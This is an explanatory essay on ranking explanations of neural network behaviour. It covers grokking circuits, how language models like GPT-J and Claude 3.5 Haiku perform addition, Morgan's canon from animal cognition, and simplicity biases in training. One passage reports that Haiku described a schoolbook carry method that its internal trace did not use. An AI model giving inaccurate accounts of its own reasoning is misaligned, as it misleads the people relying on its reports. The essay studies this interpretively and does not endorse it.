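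According to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), McCracken and colleagues argue that networks with and without attention all implement the same abstract algorithm for modular addition, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If that is right, clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out the same method, and the difference between them is less important.

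### Does a smaller norm explain the switch?

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) measures a network's complexity during grokking by compressing its parameters like a computer file and discarding detail that does not matter. The size of the compressed file, which is an upper limit on the network's complexity, rose while the network memorized and fell when it generalized. The learning coefficient, another measure of complexity, rose and fell in the same way when Cullen and colleagues estimated it for networks on the same kind of task. *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, an online discussion among researchers, describes a theory that would fit these results, in which general solutions occupy large regions of nearby settings that all work well, memorizing solutions occupy small ones, and grokking is a competition between them. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) also treats the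 switch as a matter of complexity, as its title indicates.

For trained networks, the parameter norm remains a separate measure from program length. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) equates the smallest norm that could do the job with the length of the shortest program, but trained networks do not always reach that norm. Varma and colleagues found that networks with the same general method needed quite different norms, depending on their random starting values.

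There is also evidence that a falling norm doesn't cause grokking. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) starts from the way computers round numbers. To turn scores into probabilities, a network raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose the correct answer's score is 20 higher than each of the others. Each wrong answer then adds only about two billionths as much to the total as the correct answer does. Standard 32-bit numbers keep about seven digits, so the computer rounds these additions away and gives the correct answer a probability of exactly 1. The loss is then exactly zero, so training stops with the network still memorizing.

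When the researchers replaced the exponentials with a slower-growing function, networks generalized on the usual grokking tasks without any penalty on large parameters. They concluded that grokking does not require the parameter norm to decrease. Rounding errors may also explain why Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking without weight decay or another form of regularization. Power and colleagues had already seen it without weight decay in their famous division run.

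Varma and colleagues knew of that run and called their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, slightly favors the general circuit even without weight decay, and that weight decay strengthens this bias. That is consistent with the rounding result, but it means that their theory explains the switch only when there is weight decay.

There are other explanations of grokking. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to a mismatch between training and test loss. As the weight norm varies, the training loss follows an L shape and the test loss a U shape, so at some norms the training loss is low while the test loss is high. They used this mismatch to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) attributes grokking to a different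 mismatch. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in models that are not neural networks, including linear regression, and suggest that it can occur wherever a search for solutions weighs complexity against error.

Efficiency can still rank the two circuits, because we can measure the norm each one needs whether or not norm caused the switch. But the evidence against norm removes a reason to prefer the explanation with the smaller norm before looking at the network. Training can produce the general circuit without the norm falling, and with little data the network memorizes instead, so we can't assume that training will lead to the low-norm circuit.

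### Ranking the two circuits

Most people would call rote storage the lower explanation. The two accounts fit the 3,831 training pairs equally well, so the comparison is fair. They make different predictions for the other 8,938 pairs, and which one is right depends on when in training one tests the network.

**Parameters.** Both circuits have the same raw parameter count, that of the whole network, which is about 227,000 by the sizes Nanda and colleagues give. By norm, the general circuit is lower with 3,831 training examples, but the memorizing circuit is lower with a few hundred. By sparsity, the general circuit is clearly lower in the task with three hidden entries, while in modular addition it uses few frequencies but most of the neurons. The general circuit also has a lower estimated learning coefficient in networks of the same size.

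**Description length.** Each answer is one of 113 numbers, so it takes log<sub>2</sub> 113, or 6.82 bits, to state. A table of the training answers takes about 26,100 bits, and specifying which pairs they belong to would take about 11,300 more. If the network uses the fact that the order of the two numbers does not matter, the table needs only about 3,260 answers, or 22,200 bits. With a vocabulary of 1,024 terms, "add, then take the remainder by 113" might take four terms, or 40 bits. The trigonometric method takes 22 bits to choose five of the 56 frequencies and perhaps another 300 for the formulas. Listing all the network's parameters at 32 bits each would take over seven million bits.

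A change of vocabulary could reverse the order of two accounts in the stories about Ann's keys, but here the gap is too large for that, even if defining sines and cosines took a few hundred extra bits. A smaller training set could reverse the order, but only if it were very small. By these figures, a table is shorter than the 40-bit rule for up to five answers and shorter than the trigonometric method for up to 47. By norm, the order switches between several hundred and about 2,000 examples. With 200 training pairs, the rule would therefore be lower by bits, but memorizing would be lower by norm.

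The figure of 26,100 bits measures the mechanism that the memorizing account posits, not the behaviour it explains. Every answer in the table is a correct sum, so the shortest description of the table is also "add, then take the remainder by 113", followed by the list of pairs. The table takes 26,100 bits only if the network stores its answers as unrelated facts, as it would have to if the answers were random.

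**Representations.** A memorizing circuit has up to 3,831 answers to store. The general circuit uses five frequencies, which makes 30 quantities if we count a cosine and a sine for each input and for their sum. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found that networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as the modulus. That would be 56 frequencies here, or 336 quantities, which is still far fewer than 3,831.

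But one could also count only the inner states that come between input and output, as psychologists did with thirst. Memorizing is then lower, because a pure table links each pair directly to its answer without any such states, while the general method uses the position of the sum on several dials. Researchers measured the frequencies, but the figure of 3,831 comes from the theory of what memorizing involves, because nobody has found the individual stored answers inside a network.

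**Computational power.** The Chomsky hierarchy doesn't rank these explanations, because modular addition has only finitely many input pairs. It doesn't distinguish the clock algorithm, which needs multiplication, from the pizza algorithm, which does not.

**Distance from human cognition.** People memorize multiplication tables, so rote recall is familiar, though few could memorize 3,831 arbitrary sums. To add 100 and 50 modulo 113, a person would subtract 113 from 150. Hardly anyone would look up cosines at five frequencies and see which answer they agree on, as the general method does. That method is therefore further from human thinking and ranks lower, even though it is the one that solves the problem. The clock analogy makes it a little more familiar, since people add hours by moving round a dial, but they use one dial and move in whole steps.

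**Belief-and-desire talk.** "It knows the rule" predicts a correct answer to all 12,769 pairs. At epoch 1,400 this is wrong for most of the 8,938 pairs outside the training set, and listing the network's actual answers to those pairs could take up to 61,000 bits. "It remembers the answers it has seen" predicts better at that stage, and adding "it also knows that order doesn't matter" would improve the predictions where the network uses the answer to a pair it has seen to answer the same pair in reverse order. After epoch 14,000, "It knows the rule" needs almost no exceptions.

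The period in between is hard to classify. At epoch 9,000 the network still gets most new pairs wrong, so it does not yet know the rule if having a belief means behaving predictably as if one had it. But keeping only the five frequencies already makes it much more accurate on new pairs. Someone who thinks knowledge depends on the underlying process could say that the network knows the rule but its memorized answers interfere. It is even harder to say whether the network knew the rule in the run that stayed at 55 per cent for ten million epochs.

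For the network with a modulus of 113 and 3,831 training pairs, unless noted, the results are:

| Yardstick | Memorizing circuit | Generalizing circuit | Which is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters: raw count | About 227,000 | The same 227,000 | Neither |
| Parameters: norm for a given score | Grows with the training set | Stays the same | Generalizing, but memorizing with a few hundred examples |
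| Parameters: sparsity | Large part of the network in the hidden-entries task | 6 to 8 of 1,000 neurons in that task; 5 of 56 frequencies but most neurons in addition | Generalizing in the hidden-entries task; depends on the unit in addition |
| Parameters: learning coefficient (Cullen and colleagues' networks) | At its peak | Lower after the switch | Generalizing |
| Description length | About 26,100 bits | 40 bits for the rule, roughly 320 for the trigonometry | Generalizing |
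| Representations: items stored or computed | Up to 3,831 answers | 5 frequencies, or 30 quantities | Generalizing |
| Representations: states between input and output | None, if it is a pure table | Positions on five dials | Memorizing |
| Computational power | Finite-state | Finite-state | Neither |
| Distance from human cognition | Familiar as rote recall | Unfamiliar | Generalizing |
| Belief-and-desire talk | "It remembers what it has seen" predicts better early in training | "It knows the rule" predicts better late in training | Depends on the epoch |

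## Worked ranking: how language models add

A large language model asked for 36 + 59 can answer 95 without writing out any steps. Researchers understand this process much less well than they understand the circuit for modular addition. Three teams have looked inside language models as they add. One found a large collection of narrow rules, another found something like the clock method, and the third found that the model makes two estimates in parallel.

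### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) perform the four basic operations on numbers up to 300. Their main results concern Llama3-8B. To find which parts of the model matter, they copied internal states between runs, as Prakash and colleagues did. A few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the last token, and neurons at that position produce the answer from layer 16 onwards. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 in total, account for most of the model's performance on any one operation.

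Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern, and many directly raise the scores of answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180. Others may be active because the first number is even. No single neuron picks out 158, but many small increases in score together favour it. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons to at least one type of pattern, such as a range of values or a certain remainder. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorizing every sum and following a general algorithm.

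When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applies to fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other problems. The model could still solve many of these problems, partly because each one relies on several heuristics. They also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved between step 23,000 of training, when it could first do arithmetic well, and the final step, 143,000. At every stage, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. So the heuristics seem to have accumulated gradually, whereas in the grokking networks one mechanism replaced another.

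### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. Inside them, a number has a position along a line, which gives its size, and a position on each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle of ten, for example, 36 shares a place with 6 and 46. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which each step has both a height and a direction. The full description of a number a has nine quantities:

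a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" argues that GPT-J represents numbers as helices and adds them with a version of the clock method. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for the two numbers to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 convert this into scores for the possible answers.

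To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum and replaced its internal state for the first number with the helix for a different number. This raised the score of the answer to the altered sum by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied the complete state. Using nine directions chosen by a standard statistical method to capture as much variation as possible raised it by only 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not have this effect.

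However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which neurons combine two helices into one, so their claim that the models add using trigonometry is partly a hypothesis. Their account also explains Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of their three models, least well. The evidence for a helix of the sum is weaker in this model, and they think it likely uses modified methods.

### Rough size and last digit

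Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a replacement network in which 30 million features stand in for the model's neurons, and traced which features led to which. For 36 + 59, one path goes from features for "about 36" and "about 60" to a sum of about 92. Another goes from a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough path only has to be right to within five.

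The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic exercises. In a list of references, it helped the model give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. This suggests that the feature does one piece of addition in any context that requires it, rather than storing the answer to one kind of question.

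The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The replacement network also matches the model imperfectly, so they checked their conclusions by changing features in the original model.

### Haiku's account of its own method

After the model answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the schoolbook method, but the trace for the answer showed the same two paths as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums through a separate process. Anyone who relied on the reply would have credited the model with a more human method than it used.

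Haiku's reply is partly right, since one path does look up 6 + 9, but the model gets the tens from a rough estimate instead of a carry. This one case does not show that language models can never report how they work, or that Haiku was lying, which would require it to represent its real method and conceal it. A model that writes out its steps may well follow the schoolbook method, even if it uses a different one when it answers at once.

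### Whether the accounts compete

Two of the teams studied the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and reached different descriptions that may be partly compatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves with the helix's periods to each of the 4,587 most influential neurons in GPT-J, about 1 per cent of the total. With these fits in place of the real neurons, the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance. A neuron for even results could be reading the helix's circle of two, and a neuron for results ending in 8 its circle of ten. The helix would then be how the model represents numbers, and the heuristics would be what its neurons do with them. Haiku's two paths are also consistent with this, since one depends on the last digit and the other on size.

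Waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 do not explain all the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues matched to neurons. Some of those heuristics use remainders after division by 7, 11 or 13, and no sum of these waves peaks at every seventh number. Nikankin and colleagues regard wave-like features as only part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that a model could combine the clock method with others.

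This is the main difference from the small networks trained on modular addition, where a single general circuit did nearly all the computation by the end of training. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* reports that a one-layer transformer trained on addition also works in parallel, handling the digits in separate streams with different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits. But each stream produces its own part of the answer, while the mechanisms in a large model overlap. Lindsey and colleagues also found such overlap outside arithmetic. When Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it represents Texas as an intermediate step, but a shortcut that skips this step also contributes to "Austin".

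All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and larger or newer ones may add differently. Tokenization also forces some models to add differently. Gemma-2-9B, for example, reads each digit as a separate token, so it has to combine the digits into a number before it can place that number on a helix.

### Ranking the accounts

The target behaviour is a model's answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. None of the accounts reproduces all of these answers, and the teams measured success in different ways, so any ranking is provisional.

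Judged by its number of parameters, the helix is a compact account of how the model stores numbers, but not of how it adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the helix as having only nine parameters, which makes it look lowest, but they had to fit 900 coefficients at each layer to match nine quantities to the model's internal state. Their description of the neurons needs far more, with 27 adjustable numbers per neuron and about 124,000 for the whole set.

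For description length, the errors matter most. "It adds the two numbers" is very short, but GPT-J gets 1,950 of the sums wrong, and stating which ones takes about 7,100 bits. A longer account can reduce the total length by predicting the errors. GPT-J's wrong numbers are ten too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and ten too high in 27.9 per cent. The helix account explains this, because the scores rise and fall with a period of ten, so answers ten away from the correct one also score well. Specifying one of the 198 possible wrong answers takes 7.6 bits, but only about 3.5 given these percentages. More than half of the 1,950 errors are numbers, so this saves about 4,000 bits.

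An explanation based on Haiku's two paths would predict the same errors in fewer words, since a correct last digit with a poor estimate of size gives an answer that is off by ten. That doesn't show that GPT-J has these paths. The bag-of-heuristics explanation predicts no particular errors until someone specifies which heuristics are weak. Forgetting a carry would also make an answer ten too low, but only when the last digits add up to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's errors of this kind were not significantly more common in those cases, which is evidence against the schoolbook method.

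Counting representations gives no stable result, because the number of heuristics depends on how finely one cuts them. For addition, the definitions that Nikankin and colleagues used allow all these counts:

| What counts as one heuristic | Number |
|---|---|
| A type: range, remainder, digit pattern or equal operands | 4 |
| A range that the result can fall into | 177 |
| A remainder that the first number can leave | 83 |
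| A neuron | 3,200 |

The matching rule also affects how many heuristics a neuron appears to implement. A neuron counts as implementing a heuristic if the heuristic covers at least 60 per cent of the problems that activate the neuron most. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 would therefore also match the heuristics for 140 to 170 and 160 to 190, since each covers about two-thirds of its problems. At a threshold of 70 per cent, it would match neither. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, since their feature counts change with the size of the dictionary.

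Distance from human cognition separates the accounts, but computational power cannot, just as it could not for modular addition. Haiku's paths are the closest to what people do, since many people know the one-digit sums by heart and can roughly estimate a total. The helix is the furthest and therefore ranks lowest. Kantamneni and Tegmark reduce the distance a little by pointing out that decimal digits also work in cycles of ten and a hundred.

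Saying that Llama3.1-8B "knows how to add" predicts 98.0 per cent of its answers, whichever account of how it adds is true. It therefore gives no reason to rank one account above another, and it does not explain the remaining 2 per cent.

### Simplicity as an achievement

Most people would expect a bag of heuristics to be a lower explanation than a trigonometric algorithm. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives a reason to agree, but it ranks the more compact mechanism higher, although lower explanations are usually thought to be simpler. The paper treats understanding as grasping connections. A model has conceptual understanding when one feature unites the many ways of referring to a thing. It understands the state of the world when it links such features into facts or tracks a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does with its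 board. The highest level is principled understanding, in which a model stops relying on memorized cases and finds a compact circuit that covers them all. The paper's main example is the modular addition circuit.

On this view, the simpler mechanism is the higher achievement, because a model that adds with one compact procedure understands addition better than one that needs thousands of narrow rules. Someone who says that a model "only uses heuristics" is crediting it with the more complicated machinery. Beckmann and Queloz also observe that the most parsimonious explanation of language models is that they understand nothing. A preference for simple explanations therefore favours denying understanding, even though a simple mechanism is a sign of it.

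They think a single model can work at several levels, because memorized fragments, word statistics, shallow heuristics and compact circuits can all exist in it. So they ask which mechanisms carry out a particular task and what level those mechanisms reach. By this standard, the language models' addition is a mixture of levels. Haiku uses the same feature to add numbers ending in 6 and 9 in exercises, tables and references, which is a step towards a principle. But the feature covers only one pair of last digits, so the model needs a similar one for every other pair.

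Compactness can indicate understanding only when the mechanisms being compared work. A simpler mechanism than the helix would place numbers along a straight line and add their lengths. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried this with GPT-J's internal states, which fit a straight line almost perfectly (R² of 0.997). For sums below 100, this method gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent of the time. A small deviation from the line is enough to change the answer to a neighbouring number. They conjecture that the helix's circles provide redundancy that protects against such errors. If so, the helix's extra complexity helps the model add accurately.

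## What to conclude when the yardsticks disagree

The yardsticks gave conflicting rankings of the two circuits for modular addition and of the accounts of how language models add. Even if all six ranked an explanation as lower, it would be unclear what we may conclude about it. Fitzpatrick finds four versions of Morgan's canon in the writings of psychologists and philosophers, and the versions differ on this point.

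Suppose that a model answers "the drawer" to the story about Ann's keys, that word association and belief tracking would both produce this answer, and that word association is the lower explanation.

- Under the prohibitive canon, nobody may explain the answer by a belief or any other mental state, whatever the evidence.
- Under the conservative canon, one should accept word association until evidence favours belief tracking.
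- Under the restraining canon, one should not accept belief tracking while word association remains possible, but one need not accept word association either.
- Under the cautionary canon, no conclusion follows. Researchers should simply remember to consider word association before they announce that a model tracks beliefs.

Morgan himself wavered between the conservative and restraining versions. The prohibitive one belongs to the behaviourists, and few researchers now defend it.

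Fitzpatrick objects to the conservative canon mainly because it makes people accept an explanation that the data do not favour. Observers can avoid crediting animals with too much by staying neutral until better evidence arrives. Defaulting to the lower explanation also makes it more likely that they will credit animals with too little. Carruthers, for example, argues that because first-order processes could explain the experiments on animals' knowledge of their own minds, we should for now conclude that animals have no such knowledge. Fitzpatrick calls this "armchair denialism". He also thinks the canon could discourage discoveries. Karl von Frisch needed decades to establish that honeybees tell one another where food is, and during that time people could have supposed that the bees merely followed the scent of returning foragers.

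The restraining canon is too strict if it requires researchers to rule out every lower explanation, because experiments can at most make the alternatives implausible. If it requires only that researchers take alternatives seriously, Fitzpatrick sees no reason to apply it only to higher explanations. For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists assumed, without direct evidence, that conditioning explained all animal behaviour. He accepts the cautionary canon as a teaching device because researchers have been fooled before, most famously by Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to his questioners' involuntary movements. But he thinks students need the opposite warning just as much.

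### Evidentialism

Fitzpatrick would replace all four versions with a principle he calls Evidentialism. Under it, we should not endorse an explanation if the evidence gives us no reason to prefer it to a rival, whether the rival is higher or lower. Evidence includes behaviour and other facts, such as what biologists know about the animal's brain. By this principle, someone who says a model "only matches patterns" needs evidence as much as someone who says it tracks beliefs.

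Disagreement between yardsticks is a further reason to prefer Evidentialism. For a network trained on 200 sums in modular addition, the general rule was lower when measured in bits, but memorizing was lower when measured by norm. Someone following the conservative canon would have to accept both explanations, although they contradict each other about new sums. Because each explanation is higher than the other by one of the yardsticks, the restraining canon would require accepting neither until some evidence distinguished them, which Evidentialism already recommends.

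### A contender but not the default

In *Simple Minds* (2012), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes agrees that lower explanations should not win by default, but objects that many researchers no longer consider them at all. She cites an experiment by Horner and colleagues in which six female chimpanzees chose between tokens of two colours. One colour earned the chooser a piece of banana, and the other also earned a piece for a partner in the next enclosure. The chimpanzees chose the shared reward more often, but only when a partner was there. Horner and colleagues took this as evidence against the view that chimpanzees are indifferent to one another's welfare.

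Heyes noticed that the banana came wrapped in paper that rustled loudly. Each chimpanzee heard the rustle just before she ate, so she may have come to like the sound by associating it with food. The shared reward produced two rustles instead of one, which could explain why the chimpanzees chose it. On this account, they neither knew nor cared what their partners needed.

A chimpanzee that cares about others would probably favour relatives and friends, whereas one that likes the rustle of unwrapping should choose the same way whoever her partner is. Horner and colleagues looked for an effect of kinship and friendship and found none, which supports the rustle explanation, though their measure may have been too coarse to detect one. Heyes suggests a further test in which the chooser hears rustling from the next enclosure but can see that her partner has received nothing. If she still prefers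 the token for two, she is probably choosing it for the sound.

Heyes argues that associative learning should be considered as an explanation in every case because it is so widespread, with reports of it even in a single-celled paramecium. In people, efficiency at learning associations helps predict intelligence test scores. Language models also learn which words tend to follow which, so stored associations are a reasonable candidate explanation whenever a model passes a test.

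Researchers have a stronger reason to rule out a lower process first when they already know that the animal has it. For a transformer, this would mean someone has found the simple circuit in the model itself. If a model has induction heads and the answer appeared earlier in the prompt, copying is a likely explanation, and the tester should remove the earlier appearance before concluding that the model did anything more. But the same reasoning can favour the higher explanation. Othello-GPT demonstrably represents the board, so an explanation of its next move that uses the board also starts with an advantage.

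Most researchers who study animals have not given up the canon. In *The hidden side of animal cognition research* (2021), over 70 per cent of survey respondents agreed, somewhat or strongly, that the canon is important for interpreting experiments. Many who added comments warned against applying it blindly or pointed out that it has several meanings, and those who defended it were mostly defending a related principle, such as parsimony. Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues later surveyed over 200 comparative psychologists about the canon, parsimony and whether researchers still separate associative from cognitive processes (*Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today*, 2025). *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), a commentary in the same issue of the journal, concludes from this survey that researchers still value the canon but use it more flexibly and less dogmatically than in the past.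 The comparison with the past presumably rests on what earlier psychologists wrote, since the commentary also describes the survey as the first empirical look at the question. Neither survey can show that the canon is justified, but both suggest that appealing to it without further explanation will mean different things to different readers.

### Does training favour simple explanations?

The conservative canon would be reasonable for neural networks if lower explanations of them were more often true. On Sober's view, simplicity counts only when it is a proxy for some other consideration. AIC's penalty for extra parameters, for example, is justified only where the standard assumptions behind it hold. For a trained network, simplicity would count only if some fact about networks or their training made simple results more likely.

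There is evidence of such a fact in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025). The main experiments used functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so one can write each function as a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, such lists. Mingard and colleagues gave a small network random parameters 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how far repeated patterns allow one to compress its list, as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. The probability of getting a particular function f fell steeply with its complexity:

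P(f) ∝ 2<sup>−K(f)</sup>

A function of complexity 30 is therefore about a thousand times as likely as one of complexity 40. If both fit the training data perfectly, Bayes' rule leaves this ratio unchanged. Mingard and colleagues found that calculations of this kind matched the main trends in what networks learned when trained in the usual way.

The simplicity bias supports preferring the simpler of two particular functions, but not a general expectation that the network will compute a simple one. Each function's probability falls as its complexity K rises, but the number of functions of complexity K grows as 2<sup>K</sup>, which cancels the fall. Before training, the network is therefore about as likely to compute some function of complexity 40 as some function of complexity 30.

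To test whether the bias toward simple functions matters, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by starting networks with larger random parameters. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks with the weaker bias did much worse on the test when the target function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as the average function, but this did not offset the huge number of complex functions. The networks with the stronger bias usually learned a function simpler than the correct one. If larger systems do the same, people who suspect that a model has learned a simpler rule than its developers wanted will often be right.

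However, K measures only the list of outputs, not how many parameters or representations the network uses to produce them. Two accounts of the keys stories, running records and lookbacks, can predict the same answer to every question. K is then the same for both, so the bias gives no reason to prefer either. When rival explanations predict different outputs, the bias may favour the one most people call higher. For example, a network that adds every pair correctly computes a simpler function than one that has memorized its training sums and gets most others wrong.

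The grokking networks are awkward for anyone who wants to rely on the bias, since they relied on memorized answers for a long time although the much simpler function fitted the training sums just as well. Parity is awkward too, because its rule takes a few words to state but transformers fail to learn it in a way that extends to longer strings. In its more careful form, the relation between probability and complexity is only an upper limit:

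P(f) ≲ 2<sup>−aK(f) + b</sup>

where a and b are constants. A complex function must then be improbable, but a simple one may be improbable as well.

It is also uncertain how far the result extends, because the networks were small and fully connected, not transformers. Mingard and colleagues could not do the full calculation for networks that classify images, so they used a different measure of complexity, based on how densely the boundaries between categories are packed, and found a similar pattern. They think much of the recent progress of models like GPT-4 comes from other biases that arise during training.

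Even a real bias towards simple functions would not make those functions adequate. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a problem engineers have failed to solve for decades is probably a shortcut. Such a solution may work on unseen cases from the same source but fail on slightly different ones. In the keys example, this is a reason to test the model on the glass-door version, and to doubt the simple explanation if the model passes.

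Sober's view fits this evidence well. Simplicity makes an explanation more probable here only because of how a network's parameters map onto functions, and only for one measure of simplicity and the kinds of network tested. Nothing comparable supports preferring explanations that assume fewer representations or are less like human thinking.

### Three policies

One policy is to choose a single yardstick and justify the choice by the purpose of the ranking. Description length suits someone who wants to predict a model's answers to new questions, because there are few short rules and one of them is unlikely to fit many answers by luck. Distance from human cognition suits someone who wants to use a model in place of people to try out a survey. The ranking also depends on how much the explanation has to cover. Beckers, De Houwer and Dwyer (2016), in *Reasoning Versus Association in Animal Cognition*,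 point out that a theory of human learning needs more than association, so it is unclear whether the most parsimonious theory of other mammals is a separate, simpler one or the one that also explains humans. Likewise, if researchers already need belief tracking to explain how a model continues novels, using it to explain the keys story as well adds little complexity.

People may be tempted to choose the yardstick after seeing which explanation it favours. If the results from six yardsticks were as random as coin tosses, the chance that at least one would favour a given explanation would be 63 in 64. They therefore have to choose the yardstick before measuring.

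A more cautious policy is to call an explanation lower only if no yardstick contradicts this. Six independent yardsticks, each equally likely to favour either explanation, would all agree only once in 32 times. The real ones should agree more often, since several of them reward compactness, but they disagree in both of the worked rankings. The policy works mainly when one explanation consists of the other plus something extra. For example, "It names the place where Ann left the keys, and it is worried about her" is longer than its first half alone, assumes another mental state and is closer to human thinking. We hardly need a ranking in such a case, because the AI's answer gives us no reason to think it is worried.

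The last policy is to drop the word "lower" and compare predictions, as Heyes did with the rustling paper. Beckers and colleagues recommend this as a way out of a long stalemate over whether animals reason. They note that both associative and rational theories can explain almost any result afterwards, so each side should commit to its predictions beforehand. They also suggest that opponents design the decisive experiment together. Two people who disagree about the keys could agree on a set of new stories, write down what each account predicts, and only then question the model. Beckers and colleagues admit that such collaborations are difficult and unlikely to settle every debate, since no researcher speaks for a whole camp and one experiment compares only a few specific theories.

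If two accounts predict the same answer to every question, we cannot tell them apart by testing the model on more stories. Researchers who can edit the model's internal states can still tell them apart, as Prakash and colleagues did when they copied states between runs. Someone who sees only the outputs should suspend judgement or claim only what the two accounts have in common. If a decision cannot wait, such as whether to let the model handle private messages, it should depend on how bad each mistake would be, not on which account is lower.

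This policy seems the best way to find out which explanation is true, because it doesn't depend on a choice of yardstick. Voudouris argues in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization* that ideas about simplicity can still help researchers think of new hypotheses, even if they are a poor guide to choosing between them. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* argues that a research community benefits most when some researchers favour human-like explanations and others resist them, so each has reason to follow their own hunch. That only works if they eventually test their hunches against each other.

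### Reporting a ranking

Anyone who still wants to say that one explanation is lower than another can make the claim checkable by following five steps:

1. State the target behaviour, including the inputs and how precisely an explanation has to match the outputs.
2. Write both explanations exactly enough to predict outputs for new inputs, and check that they are at the same level and really compete.
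3. Before measuring anything, name the yardstick, the reason for choosing it, and whether it applies to the theory or to the mechanism.
4. Repeat the measurement with a different setting, such as another vocabulary or more data, and report any reversal.
5. Separately, report the evidence about which explanation is true, beginning with a case where they predict different things.

Using the invented figures for the two accounts of the keys stories, such a report might read: "In a vocabulary of 1,024 terms, the richer account is 68 bits shorter than the lean one on 1,000 answers. On 100 answers, it is 63 bits longer." A reader can dispute the vocabulary or ask for more answers, but can't do either if the report only says "it's just matching patterns".

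The choices that need reporting differ from one yardstick to another:

| Yardstick | What it measures | Arbitrary choice | Cases it cannot rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | The theory with AIC or BIC; the mechanism with norm or the learning coefficient | Formula, amount of data, estimator settings | By raw count, any two accounts of the same network |
| Description length | Usually the theory; the mechanism if one writes out what the network stores | Vocabulary | Accounts that predict equally well and differ by less than a change of vocabulary would |
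| Posited representations | The mechanism, as the theory describes it | What counts as one representation | Accounts with the same number of states but different contents, such as "Ann believes" and "someone has informed Ann" |
| Computational power | The mechanism | Whether inputs have a maximum length, and whether the model may write out steps | Tasks with finitely many inputs, and accounts on the same level |
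| Distance from human cognition | Behaviour with error consistency; the mechanism with comparisons of internal states | Which people, which tasks and which measure of likeness | With error consistency, tests on which either side is perfect or at chance |
| Economy of belief-and-desire talk | The theory | Which goals to allow, and whether to count the length of the planning procedure | Two mechanisms that fit the same belief, such as two ways in which a model that "knows how to add" might do it |
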